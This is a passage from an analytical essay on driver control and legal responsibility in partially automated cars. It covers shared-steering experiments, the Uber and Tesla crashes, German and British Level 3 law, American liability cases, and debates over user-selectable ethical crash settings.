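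With shared steering, drivers reacted faster to the failure, by more than one standard deviation, and kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist. They also intervened more often and needed less force. There was no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and the automation pushed against each other.

The difference in reaction time may partly reflect how it was measured. George and colleagues timed the driver's response from the start of a conflict between the two forces on the wheel for shared steering, but from the moment control was transferred for traded steering. The longer time to collision is better evidence of a real benefit because it doesn't depend on when timing started, though the effect was smaller. The researchers used simple versions of both designs, without the audible warnings a production car would have, and regard their results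 as preliminary.

### Feeling in control

After each run, the participants rated their control, responsibility, safety and trust. Slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of having enough control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

One possible explanation is complacency, since people who feel in control may watch less carefully. But drivers using shared steering reported more control and reacted faster, so complacency can't explain the whole pattern. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which makes drivers feel more in control. If so, drivers may feel most in control just after a near miss.

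Other ratings were also poor guides to what was happening. Drivers were more likely to feel that the car understood them when the wheel resisted them less, although the car was following a fixed path and understood nothing about them. Of the 15 predicted links between behaviour and feelings, the data supported only this one. Drivers felt responsible with both designs, which suggests that telling people they are responsible is enough to make them feel it, even if they can do little to prevent a crash.

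*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, an earlier study by Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), found a similar gap in interviews with 99 people who used Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta on real roads. The researchers searched the transcripts for passages about braking, accelerating and steering, then classified whether the car had done what the driver wanted and how the driver felt about it.

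In all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. Drivers felt safe in 54 passages, but in 13 of those the car had also failed to do what they wanted. Some drivers felt safe anyway because they could step in. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking, and another braked when the car was slow to stop at a sign.

That confidence may be justified for a late stop at a sign the driver can see well ahead, but it would be misplaced in a two-second emergency. The interviews can't show whether these drivers would have intervened in time. They also come from an earlier study that recruited participants through social media, so these users may be more enthusiastic than the average owner. Even so, both studies suggest that manufacturers and regulators shouldn't accept a driver's feeling of control as evidence that the driver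 has it.

### Three crashes with a driver at the wheel

In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) examined three crashes in which a human sat within reach of the wheel and pedals: a Tesla that drove into a lorry in Florida in 2016, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California two months later.

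The Uber crash shows most clearly that a person can have the controls and still be unable to use them in time. The car's sensors registered the pedestrian 6 seconds before impact, and its software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary. But Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and the system was not designed to alert the operator. She was distracted and intervened less than a second before impact.

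An alarm at 1.3 seconds would probably have come too late, because it would have given her even less time than in the motorway example. An alarm at 6 seconds might have been early enough, but the software had not yet detected that the pedestrian was in danger. The company relied on her to handle the emergency but gave her neither a warning nor a car that would brake while she looked up.

Calvert and colleagues conclude that none of the three vehicles was under meaningful human control. All three failed the tracking condition because they did not brake or swerve when they were about to hit someone, as a car should. Calvert and colleagues judge that the tracing condition also failed, because the drivers probably overestimated how well they could monitor the system and react. The manufacturers knew their systems' limits but relied on disclaimers that made the driver responsible, so they didn't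 fully accept their own responsibility. Formally, there was no responsibility gap, because the driver could take control at any moment.

The argument depends on whether failing to watch is the driver's fault or a predictable effect of the design. Calvert and colleagues favour the design explanation, citing research in which people who only monitor a system lose track of what is happening around them. But that research is about drivers in general, and Calvert and colleagues had no information about the driver's state in either Tesla crash. The design can contribute both when a driver drifts off despite trying to concentrate and when a driver picks up a phone, but the driver with the phone could have avoided the crash more easily.

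Because the three crashes were chosen for their bad outcomes, they can't show how often such gaps do harm, and Calvert and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary driver might not have prevented them either. Their case is still strong enough to reject the inference that a driver who could have taken over was therefore in control. These drivers had much more authority than ability, which violates the earlier rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, or authority exceed ability.

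### When overriding the car helps

An override is most useful when the driver can see something the car has missed, as in the silent failures in the simulator and the Florida crash, where the Tesla didn't detect the lorry. An override also helps when the car detects something that isn't there and brakes hard in front of other traffic.

The same action can make things worse for everyone when the car's response is correct. In the motorway example, suppose the car brakes fully as soon as the stopped car appears. After one second it has slowed to 71 km/h and is 16 m from the stopped car. If the operator does nothing, it will hit the stopped car at 41 km/h. But if the operator looks up, sees the stopped car and instinctively steers left, as many people would, the override releases the brakes. The car needs about 18 m to move 2 m sideways at 71 km/h, so it still clips the stopped car at that speed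 while moving into the motorcyclist's lane.

Keeping a foot on the accelerator cancels the car's automatic braking, whether the car is reacting to a false alarm or to a pedestrian the driver hasn't noticed. One of the interviewed Tesla users recalled the car braking for the vehicle ahead faster than the driver could have, and overriding it then would have been a mistake.

It is hard to tell from takeover experiments how often overrides help or harm, because the experiments record what the driver did but usually not what the car would have done if left alone. The simulator study of shared steering tested only situations in which the human knew better than the automation. George and colleagues say future work should cover the reverse, such as emergency braking. Manufacturers could replay real overrides in simulation, with and without the human's input, to see which outcome was worse.

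When the driver and the car disagree, the one more likely to be right in that situation should prevail, and overall error rates aren't enough to determine which one that is. A driver who has watched the road for the past minute and steers firmly away from something may well have seen what the sensors missed, while one who looked up half a second ago has probably seen only the most obvious danger. It makes sense for the car to yield easily to the attentive driver and resist the one who has just looked up, as Regulation 157 already requires for steering.

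This works only if the car can judge the driver's attention. In their review, Liang and colleagues rate sensors in the steering wheel and pedals as widely validated for predicting takeover time. They describe gaze-tracking cameras as strong predictors of delay, but also as an emerging method that is sensitive to lighting and obstructions. A camera also can't confirm that a driver looking at the road understands what is happening.

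Monitoring the operator can help more when the car has advance notice of an emergency. Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive deadline, which adds a safety margin to the predicted takeover time for the current operator. If the car detects that the operator is holding a phone, it could request a takeover earlier. This can't help when an obstacle first appears 40 m away, because the car can't issue the request any earlier. The car could, however, slow down or leave a longer gap whenever its operator is not ready.

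Training and clear information matter too, even for professionals. In *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) cite the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Faulty sensors gave wrong readings to a new automatic control system. The pilots didn't know the system was installed and did not manage to intervene. A car owner with no training and about a second to act is in a much weaker position.

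Shared steering may be the best remedy for silent failures because it keeps the driver involved before anything goes wrong. But it works only while the driver is holding the wheel, and ideally watching the road, and manufacturers sell Level 3 systems on the promise that drivers don't have to do either. A manufacturer could require both and get a more effective override, but its system would then be much closer to Level 2.

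## What does the law expect of the person in the car?

A driver who fails to prevent a crash is not necessarily legally at fault. Courts compare the driver with a reasonable person in the same position and consider how much time that person would have had to act. The operator in the motorway example has about two seconds, so their legal position depends mostly on what they were doing earlier and whether the law allowed it.

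### Negligence and sudden emergencies

In English and American law, drivers are liable for negligence if they owe someone a duty of care, drive less carefully than a reasonable driver would and injure that person as a result. Inexperience is no excuse. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner on her third lesson hit a lamp post and injured her instructor, and the English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver. Someone using a Level 3 system for the first time probably couldn't plead inexperience either.

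But the standard does not require drivers to do the impossible. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1997), a lorry driver crashed because an undiagnosed illness had impaired his brain. The same court found him not negligent because he had no reason to know he was unfit to drive.

Courts also make allowance for sudden emergencies. In *Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat* (1988), a car cut in front of a coach in Hong Kong. The coach driver braked and swerved, and the coach skidded across the central reservation into a bus, killing a passenger. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court of appeal, asked whether the coach driver had reacted reasonably to the emergency and found that he had.

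Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American case law, a sudden emergency that requires a rapid decision is a factor in judging whether a person's choice was reasonable. But someone who acts reasonably once the emergency has begun may still be liable for careless conduct that caused it. Some states no longer give juries a separate instruction on emergencies. The Colorado Supreme Court abolished its instruction in *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013) because the ordinary standard of reasonable care already takes the circumstances into account and the extra instruction could mislead jurors.

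The second part matters most for automated vehicles. A Level 2 driver who is looking at a phone when the stopped car appears has helped to create the emergency through carelessness, so the allowance is little help. A Level 3 operator with a legal right to look away has not been careless in the same way. If each looks up, steers left in panic and hits the motorcyclist, a court could reasonably hold the Level 2 driver liable and excuse the Level 3 operator.

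What counts as reasonable in a Level 3 car therefore depends heavily on what legislation lets the operator do.

### The treaty requirement for a driver

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968) binds most European countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. It requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. States have never read "control" to mean the ability to prevent every collision, because no driver could meet that standard.

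Two amendments adapted the treaty to automation. Under the first, in force since 2016, a driving system is compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets international vehicle regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty does not require that the driver have time to use the override.

The second amendment added Article 34 *bis*, which treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. This applies only in the country whose rules the system meets. The official English text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021). The article took effect on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* in the Dutch treaty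 database, Verdragenbank.

Article 34 *bis* lets a country allow vehicles to operate without a human driver but doesn't determine who is liable for a crash. Countries can therefore give the person in the driver's seat very different duties.

### Germany: free to look away, but ready to return

Germany legislated for Level 3 in 2017 and kept the driver. Under section 1a of its Road Traffic Act, anyone who switches on the system and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even while not steering. Section 1b sets out what that driver may and must do, in the wording printed in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*. Drivers may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must remain receptive enough to take over at any time. They must do so without delay in two situations:

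- when the system asks them to
- when they recognise, or obvious circumstances should make them recognise, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

"Without delay" means without culpable hesitation, and courts must judge each case on its facts, according to the federal government's review of the law, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (Bundesregierung, 2021). The government explained that the permission to look away protects drivers from an accusation of negligence. This permission does not extend to driver assistance, where turning away from the road can still be negligent.

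The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, objected that the draft law shifted the remaining risks largely onto the driver. The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, a consumer federation, complained in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the draft didn't define when a request to take over was timely. The law as passed requires "sufficient" time in reserve but still doesn't specify a number of seconds. For motorway systems approved under Regulation 157, the usual minimum of ten seconds largely fills that gap.

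Section 1b also seems to require less in an emergency than its critics feared. The second situation concerns the conditions for using the system, such as the type of road or the weather, and a stationary car on an approved motorway doesn't change those conditions. If the car in the motorway example brakes correctly and issues no transition demand, section 1b doesn't clearly require the operator to intervene. But if the operator happens to see that the car isn't braking, the duty to take over probably applies, even if there is no time to fulfil it, because the system is plainly not working as intended.

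Section 1a requires that the driver be able to override or switch off the system at any time. Regulation 157 allows a car to resist when the driver steers towards a motorcyclist, but such a car arguably doesn't comply with a literal reading of section 1a. No court appears to have resolved the conflict.

Parliament revised these sections in 2026, but only to replace "highly or fully automated" with "automated", which doesn't change the operator's duties. The change appears in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), which the Bundestag passed in March and the Bundesrat consented to in May. The new term has presumably taken effect, because another part of the bill, on the time limit for pursuing traffic offences, has applied since 1 July (Pappelbaum, *Neue Verjährungsfrist für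 Bußgeldbescheide ab 1. Juli 2026*, 2026).

### Who pays in Germany

Victims in Germany don't need to show that the operator broke section 1b. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries even without fault, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). The only general exception is force majeure, which does not normally include a failure of the automation. Victims can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The 2017 law doubled the maximum payment for personal injury under this strict liability to €10 million in cases where an automated system was in use, according to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, by the law firm CMS.

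The driver is liable as well, but only if at fault. The court presumes that the driver was careless unless the driver proves otherwise. This is awkward for someone who was lawfully reading a message and didn't see what happened before the crash.

German law requires the car to store when the system was on and when it requested a takeover, along with the car's position. If the data contain no takeover request before the impact, the driver has good evidence that they didn't ignore one. The data are less helpful when the dispute is about "obvious circumstances", because they don't show what the driver should have noticed.

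Strict liability weakens one common argument for blaming the operator, that somebody must compensate the motorcyclist. Under German law, the motorcyclist can recover damages up to a cap without a finding that the operator was careless. The operator's fault still matters for damages above the cap and in criminal law, where the prosecution has to prove it.

### Britain: the user-in-charge

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* instead creates a new legal role, the *user-in-charge*. This is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not controlling it, while an authorised feature that requires such a person is switched on. Each authorisation must specify whether the feature needs a user-in-charge and where and when it may operate, according to *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* by 39 Essex Chambers.

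Under section 47, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. If the car brakes too late or swerves into another lane, the person in the seat is not guilty of careless or dangerous driving. The law firm SHMA notes in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* that a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

The immunity covers signals and lights, but not the driver's condition or qualifications, so it doesn't protect someone who is drunk or has no licence. The user-in-charge also generally counts as the driver for offences unrelated to the manner of driving. Immunity ends when the user-in-charge takes control or when the time to respond to a transition demand runs out.

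Section 47 also protects people for a short time after they take over. For example, the system might drive too close to a lorry and hand back control just before a collision. The new driver is still immune if the crash results from the system's driving, unless their own driving fell below the standard of a "careful and competent driver in the circumstances" and contributed to the crash. This protection is similar to the allowance for sudden emergencies, but it is set out in an Act of Parliament.

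The immunity covers only criminal offences. For compensation, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the crash was wholly due to that person negligently letting the vehicle start driving itself when this was inappropriate.

British drivers can't rely on the immunity yet. The August 2024 copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks its definition of "user-in-charge" as not in force, and the government has since planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. So in late 2026, the person at the wheel of a private car in Britain has a driver's ordinary duties.

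### American state law

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. Florida's traffic law treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when it is switched on, even if someone is in the driver's seat, unless the context requires otherwise. California's autonomous vehicle legislation defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who caused the technology to engage.

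So the operator of the same Level 3 car could be a human in California and a computer in Florida. These definitions mainly determine who has to comply with traffic rules. Courts still decide whether the person in the seat was negligent, largely under state common law. The definitions also don't affect Level 2 cars, in which the human is still the driver in every state.

### How the duty changes during a journey

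Before the journey, the operator must be fit to drive, hold a licence and use the system only where its approval allows, all of which they control. They must also check the system beforehand, which is harder while manufacturers publish so little about their emergency rules. A court could fairly blame an operator who switched on a motorway system with a sensor caked in mud and ignored the warnings, but it would be harder to blame someone who used the system as approved, at 100 km/h, without knowing how it would treat a motorcyclist.

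German law requires the operator of a Level 3 system to stay receptive while the system is driving and to notice obvious problems. Operators have enough control to meet this duty, since most people can notice other drivers sounding their horns, heavy snow or the car stopping for no apparent reason, even while reading. But they don't have enough control to catch a silent failure, such as the system not detecting a stationary car. A duty to do that would require them to watch the road, which would contradict their permission to look away.

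A Level 2 driver can put the phone away at any time, so the duty to watch continuously is physically possible to meet. But it requires sustained attention that people can manage for some minutes and probably not for a whole journey.

Once the car issues a transition demand, the operator must take over promptly. Ten seconds is enough for most people, judging by the takeover experiments. The phrase "without culpable hesitation" allows for individual differences. Someone who needs eight seconds to look around and understand a busy motorway has not hesitated culpably, but someone who finishes typing a message first has. The British rule is less flexible because the immunity ends with the transition period, however good the reason for a late response. Even then, a person who had a stroke during those ten seconds would probably have a defence on the reasoning in *Mansfield v Weetabix*.

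During the emergency manoeuvre, the operator has almost no useful control, and German and British law require almost nothing of them as long as they leave the controls alone. The difficult case is an operator who intervenes. In Britain, someone who grabs the wheel probably stops being a user-in-charge, because a user-in-charge is by definition not controlling the vehicle. An operator who tries to help may therefore lose the immunity they would have kept by doing nothing. This rule looks perverse if the car has failed to detect the obstacle, but it makes more sense if the car is already braking correctly, because a late swerve could then do more harm than good. In either case, the courts would have to judge the intervention by what a careful driver could have done in about a second.

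After the crash, an uninjured operator again has as much control as any other driver. In Germany and Britain, drivers in a crash that injures someone must stop and identify themselves, and German law also requires people to give reasonable help. Automation is no good reason to relax these duties, since a person who was reading a message when the car crashed can still call an ambulance.

### How American law has treated supervisors

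The best-known cases are American, and in all of them the human was supposed to be watching the road.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing an automated driving system rather than ordinary driver assistance, but it employed the test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to supervise the system throughout. Her position was therefore much closer to that of a Level 2 driver than a Level 3 operator.

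The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the drive. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

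They also named Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. The company had assessed the risks poorly and done too little about operators' tendency to become complacent. It had reduced the crew from two people to one, and managers seldom reviewed the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones. Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk also contributed.

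A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no jury decided how much her inattention mattered compared with Uber's decisions.

*People v. Riad* involved driver assistance in a private car. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified at a preliminary hearing that sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel, but that nobody had braked during the six minutes before the crash. The hand on the wheel evidently did not prove that Riad was supervising the car.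 He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023.

*Benavides v. Tesla* gives the fullest picture because it reached a jury. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

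McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had monitored their attention poorly and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in its way.

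In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million.

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. That brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In early 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the figures may change.

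These cases give limited guidance about Level 3. Riad and McGee were using driver assistance and Vasquez was a paid supervisor, so none had a right to look away. The two guilty or no-contest pleas set no precedent about how much supervision is reasonable. *Benavides* is more informative because the jury could blame both the driver for looking away and the manufacturer for making him more likely to do so. But a jury verdict doesn't bind other courts, and no one asked the jurors what an operator should do when the law lets the operator read.

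No court appears to have decided a case about a Level 3 operator who was lawfully looking away when an emergency began.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that people often blame the wrong person after an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is the nearest human, who may have had very little control but takes the blame, protecting the technological system and the reputation of those behind it.

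One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, and their inputs stalled the aircraft. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish stresses that the pilots had little practice in flying by hand because of automation, and that the automation then returned control to them at the worst moment. Another example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

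The Tempe crash fits her description in one respect. Uber decided how the car would respond in an emergency, how many people would supervise it and how closely managers would check them, yet only Vasquez was convicted. Criminal law makes this outcome more likely because a prosecutor has to prove an individual's guilt, and it is much easier to prove that one person looked at a phone than that one manager's staffing decision killed someone. A criminal court also cannot divide fault by percentage, as a civil jury can.

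Vasquez still had a real duty. She accepted a job whose main purpose was to watch the road, and other people's safety depended on her doing it. The danger was visible early enough for an attentive person to act. If the known difficulty of monitoring excused supervisors entirely, they would have less reason to put their phones away, which is the part of the task they can most easily control.

Elish's argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of who else escapes blame than as a defence of every supervisor. Vasquez can be held responsible for looking at her phone, and Uber for relying on one poorly supervised person. In *Benavides*, for example, the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver and still made the manufacturer pay. The kind of inattention that caused the crash also matters. A supervisor whose mind wanders after two hours has a much better excuse than one who picks up a phone,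 although a court may find it hard to tell the two apart afterwards.

The criticism applies with much more force to the Level 3 operator in the motorway example, who has not promised to watch the road and cannot respond usefully in the time available. Convicting them of failing to prevent the collision would punish them for lacking an ability the manufacturer told them they would not need. Britain's immunity, once in force, should rule out such a conviction. In Germany, the operator's protection depends on courts reading "obvious circumstances" narrowly, so that the operator is not expected to notice every obstacle a watching driver would have seen.

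## Who has control before the journey begins?

In the motorway example, the operator can do almost nothing useful in the two seconds before the crash, so any human control over what the car does must come from earlier decisions. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. A fixed emergency rule offers only indirect control. The occupant might exercise it by choosing the rule, the manufacturer's programmers by writing it, and legislators and regulators by requiring or forbidding it.

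### Should the occupant choose?

The philosopher Jason Millar invented a case called the tunnel problem. A car is approaching a one-lane tunnel when a child runs into the road and trips. The car can't brake in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve and harm the person inside. According to Queen's University's *The ethics of driverless cars*, Millar is mainly interested in who should make this decision.

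Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* argues that the occupant should have control. It compares designers to doctors, whom medical ethics condemns for making deeply personal decisions for patients able to decide for themselves. In its view, whether to die for a child is just as personal, so a designer who makes that decision for drivers subjects them to "paternalism by design". In The Conversation's *Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life?*, the same writer adds that engineers need to recognise the limits of their moral authority. He has made a similar case about implanted heart defibrillators, which he thinks need an on/off switch.

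Millar thinks buyers should be able to choose an "ethics package", although he doesn't think every conceivable package would be acceptable. According to a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, his view assumes that the tunnel problem has no right answer and that a fixed program would alienate owners from their own moral convictions.

Millar's medical analogy supports an owner's choice to swerve into the tunnel wall, but not a choice to hit the child. A patient who refuses treatment accepts a risk to their own life, as does an owner who tells the car to swerve. An owner who tells the car to hit the child is deciding about somebody else's life, which no hospital would let a patient do. Bracanović makes a similar point about consent in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. He can presume that a delivery driver agrees to bring him a pizza, but not that the driver agrees to be run over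 to stop his car from hitting a lorry. He also cites a poll in which 64 per cent of participants would sacrifice a child to save themselves. If that is typical, most people would use the freedom Millar defends to choose to hit the child, which his analogy doesn't support.

### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes how such a choice might work, using an imaginary dial with three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in egoistic mode it does the reverse. In impartial mode, everyone's life has the same importance, so the car might choose whatever leads to the fewest deaths.

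Real crashes involve probabilities, so they also describe a dial that moves continuously. The passenger's life has a weight of x and a third party's life has a weight of 1 − x. Suppose that swerving would kill the passenger with probability p, and that staying on course would kill the third party with probability q. The car swerves if

x × p < (1 − x) × q.

At x = 0.6, the passenger counts for one and a half times as much as the third party. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, the weighted risk is 0.30 for the passenger and 0.36 for the third party, so the car swerves. If q is 0.7, the third party's weighted risk falls to 0.28 and the car stays on course, whereas with equal weights it would swerve. At x = 0.95, the car would stay on course and kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10 per cent risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful. They leave each legal system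 to decide how much selfishness to allow, and would hold both the manufacturer and the passenger liable if the dial permitted an illegal setting.

Their main argument for the dial is legal. A human driver who stays on course and kills pedestrians to save their own life may be able to plead *necessity*, a defence for people who cause proportionate harm to escape a serious danger they did not create. A programmer faces no such danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence would cover them. Contissa and colleagues think it might cover a passenger who chose the setting, because the passenger's own life is at stake.

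The legal defence of necessity usually requires a present danger, and nobody is in danger while an owner adjusts a dial in the driveway. A human driver may be excused for letting a car run into several people instead of steering it into one, but Contissa and colleagues think this distinction disappears when somebody sets the car's behaviour beforehand. It is hard to see why choosing in advance should remove that excuse but leave the necessity defence intact.

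### When everyone protects themselves

Gogoll and Müller, in *Autonomous cars* (2017), argue that personal settings would leave everyone worse off. They imagine three people in two cars, one travelling alone and two together, with each equally likely to be alone. In a crash where only one car's occupants can survive, cars that minimise harm always sacrifice the lone traveller, so each person faces a 1/3 risk of dying.

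Now suppose that both cars protect their own occupants and that either is equally likely to get its way. The expected number of deaths is

½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5,

and each person's risk rises to 1/2.

The next table shows the risk to one of the three, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna. When she and the others choose differently, the table uses the same assumption about which car determines the outcome.

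| Johanna's risk of dying | Others minimise harm | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna protects herself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If the others minimise harm, Johanna can cut her risk from 1/3 to 1/6 by protecting herself. Her car saves her half the time, and the rest of the time the other car sacrifices her only if she is alone (1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6). If the others protect themselves, she also does better by doing the same. Everyone else can reason this way, so they all end up with a risk of 1/2 instead of 1/3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to use the setting that minimises harm to everyone affected.

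The arithmetic depends on people not knowing where they will sit. A commuter who always drives alone would die in all of these crashes under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish. A parent who always has a child on board would never die under the mandatory setting. The table alone therefore doesn't show that the rule benefits everybody. Gogoll and Müller could reply that people should choose rules without regard to their own position, but that is a moral argument.

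The table also leaves out people who have no setting to choose. The motorcyclist in the motorway example can't respond to cars with selfish settings by choosing a selfish setting too. This gives the state a stronger reason to limit occupants' choices than the prisoner's dilemma does, because the reason holds even if drivers don't benefit from the limit.

### What people say they want

The best-known evidence that drivers would choose selfish settings comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015). They ran six online surveys with about 1,900 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each.

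In the first survey, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval of the sacrifice was 23 per cent when it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number of lives saved. Another group imagined themselves in the car with a companion, in some cases a family member. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that would protect them.

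Participants didn't want the government to solve this problem. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when the sacrifice would save ten people. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if the government didn't regulate the car's crash rules and 21 if the government required the car to minimise casualties.

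Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that regulation could increase deaths by putting people off safer cars. In an invented example, automated cars cause half as many deaths per kilometre as human drivers and cover 40 per cent of all distance driven. If a harm-minimising rule prevented a further 1 per cent of the automated cars' deaths, a fall in their share from 40 to 39.6 per cent would cancel the benefit. Such a small fall would be enough because the dilemmas that the rule covers are rare.

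But the surveys are weak evidence that sales would fall. Participants answered questions about a car they couldn't buy, just after reading scenarios in which it killed them. Actual buyers hear little about emergency rules and may care more about price. Bonnefon and colleagues describe their results as early public sentiment about a new issue, and that sentiment may change.

The *Moral Machine* experiment was far larger. Edmond Awad and colleagues, including Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, built a website that showed visitors pairs of outcomes for an unavoidable crash and asked which they preferred. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) reports about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer and the young over the old. A young character was 49 percentage points more likely to be spared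 than an old one. Visitors also tended to spare people of higher social status, such as executives, over homeless people.

These preferences varied between countries. For example, the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than in the group that included much of Latin America. The visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young men, so their 40 million answers don't represent the world's population. The scenarios also specified who would die, which a real car can never predict with certainty.

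Even a perfectly representative survey couldn't justify a rule. Bracanović points out that a majority can be wrong, and that a referendum wouldn't settle whether capital punishment is right. The preference for executives over homeless people is another example, since hardly anyone would defend a car that acted on it. The preference for the young conflicts with Germany's ban on distinguishing between victims by age, and public bias against older pedestrians is a reason to keep such a ban. Surveys can help predict which rules the public will resist and show where a rule needs explaining, but they can't establish that the people a rule endangers have no legitimate complaint.

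### Does a setting give control or transfer blame?

Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly chooses one version of a moral algorithm is to blame for what it does. The answer depends largely on what counts as choosing "knowingly", because the tracing condition requires both understanding and acceptance of responsibility.

An ethical knob doesn't provide that understanding by itself. In the invented planner figures for the motorway example, the car swerves towards the motorcyclist instead of braking in its lane once its customer's life counts for more than about 2.1 times anyone else's, which happens at about x = 0.68 on the continuous dial. An operator who moved the dial from 0.65 to 0.70 would reverse the car's decision, but would see only a slightly higher number and probably think they had asked for a little more protection.

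The manufacturer would still control most of the calculation, because the occupant sets only one weight, while engineers decide how the car estimates probabilities and injuries and which paths it considers. If the car underestimates the risk to the motorcyclist, it could swerve even with the dial set to impartial.

Even so, Contissa and colleagues would assign responsibility for these fundamental choices to the user. Unless it offered an illegal setting, the manufacturer would be no more liable than the maker of a conventional car. They think this could make automated cars easier to bring to market. A manufacturer might therefore welcome the dial for reasons other than its customers' autonomy. The dial would make the user what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system that other people largely designed.

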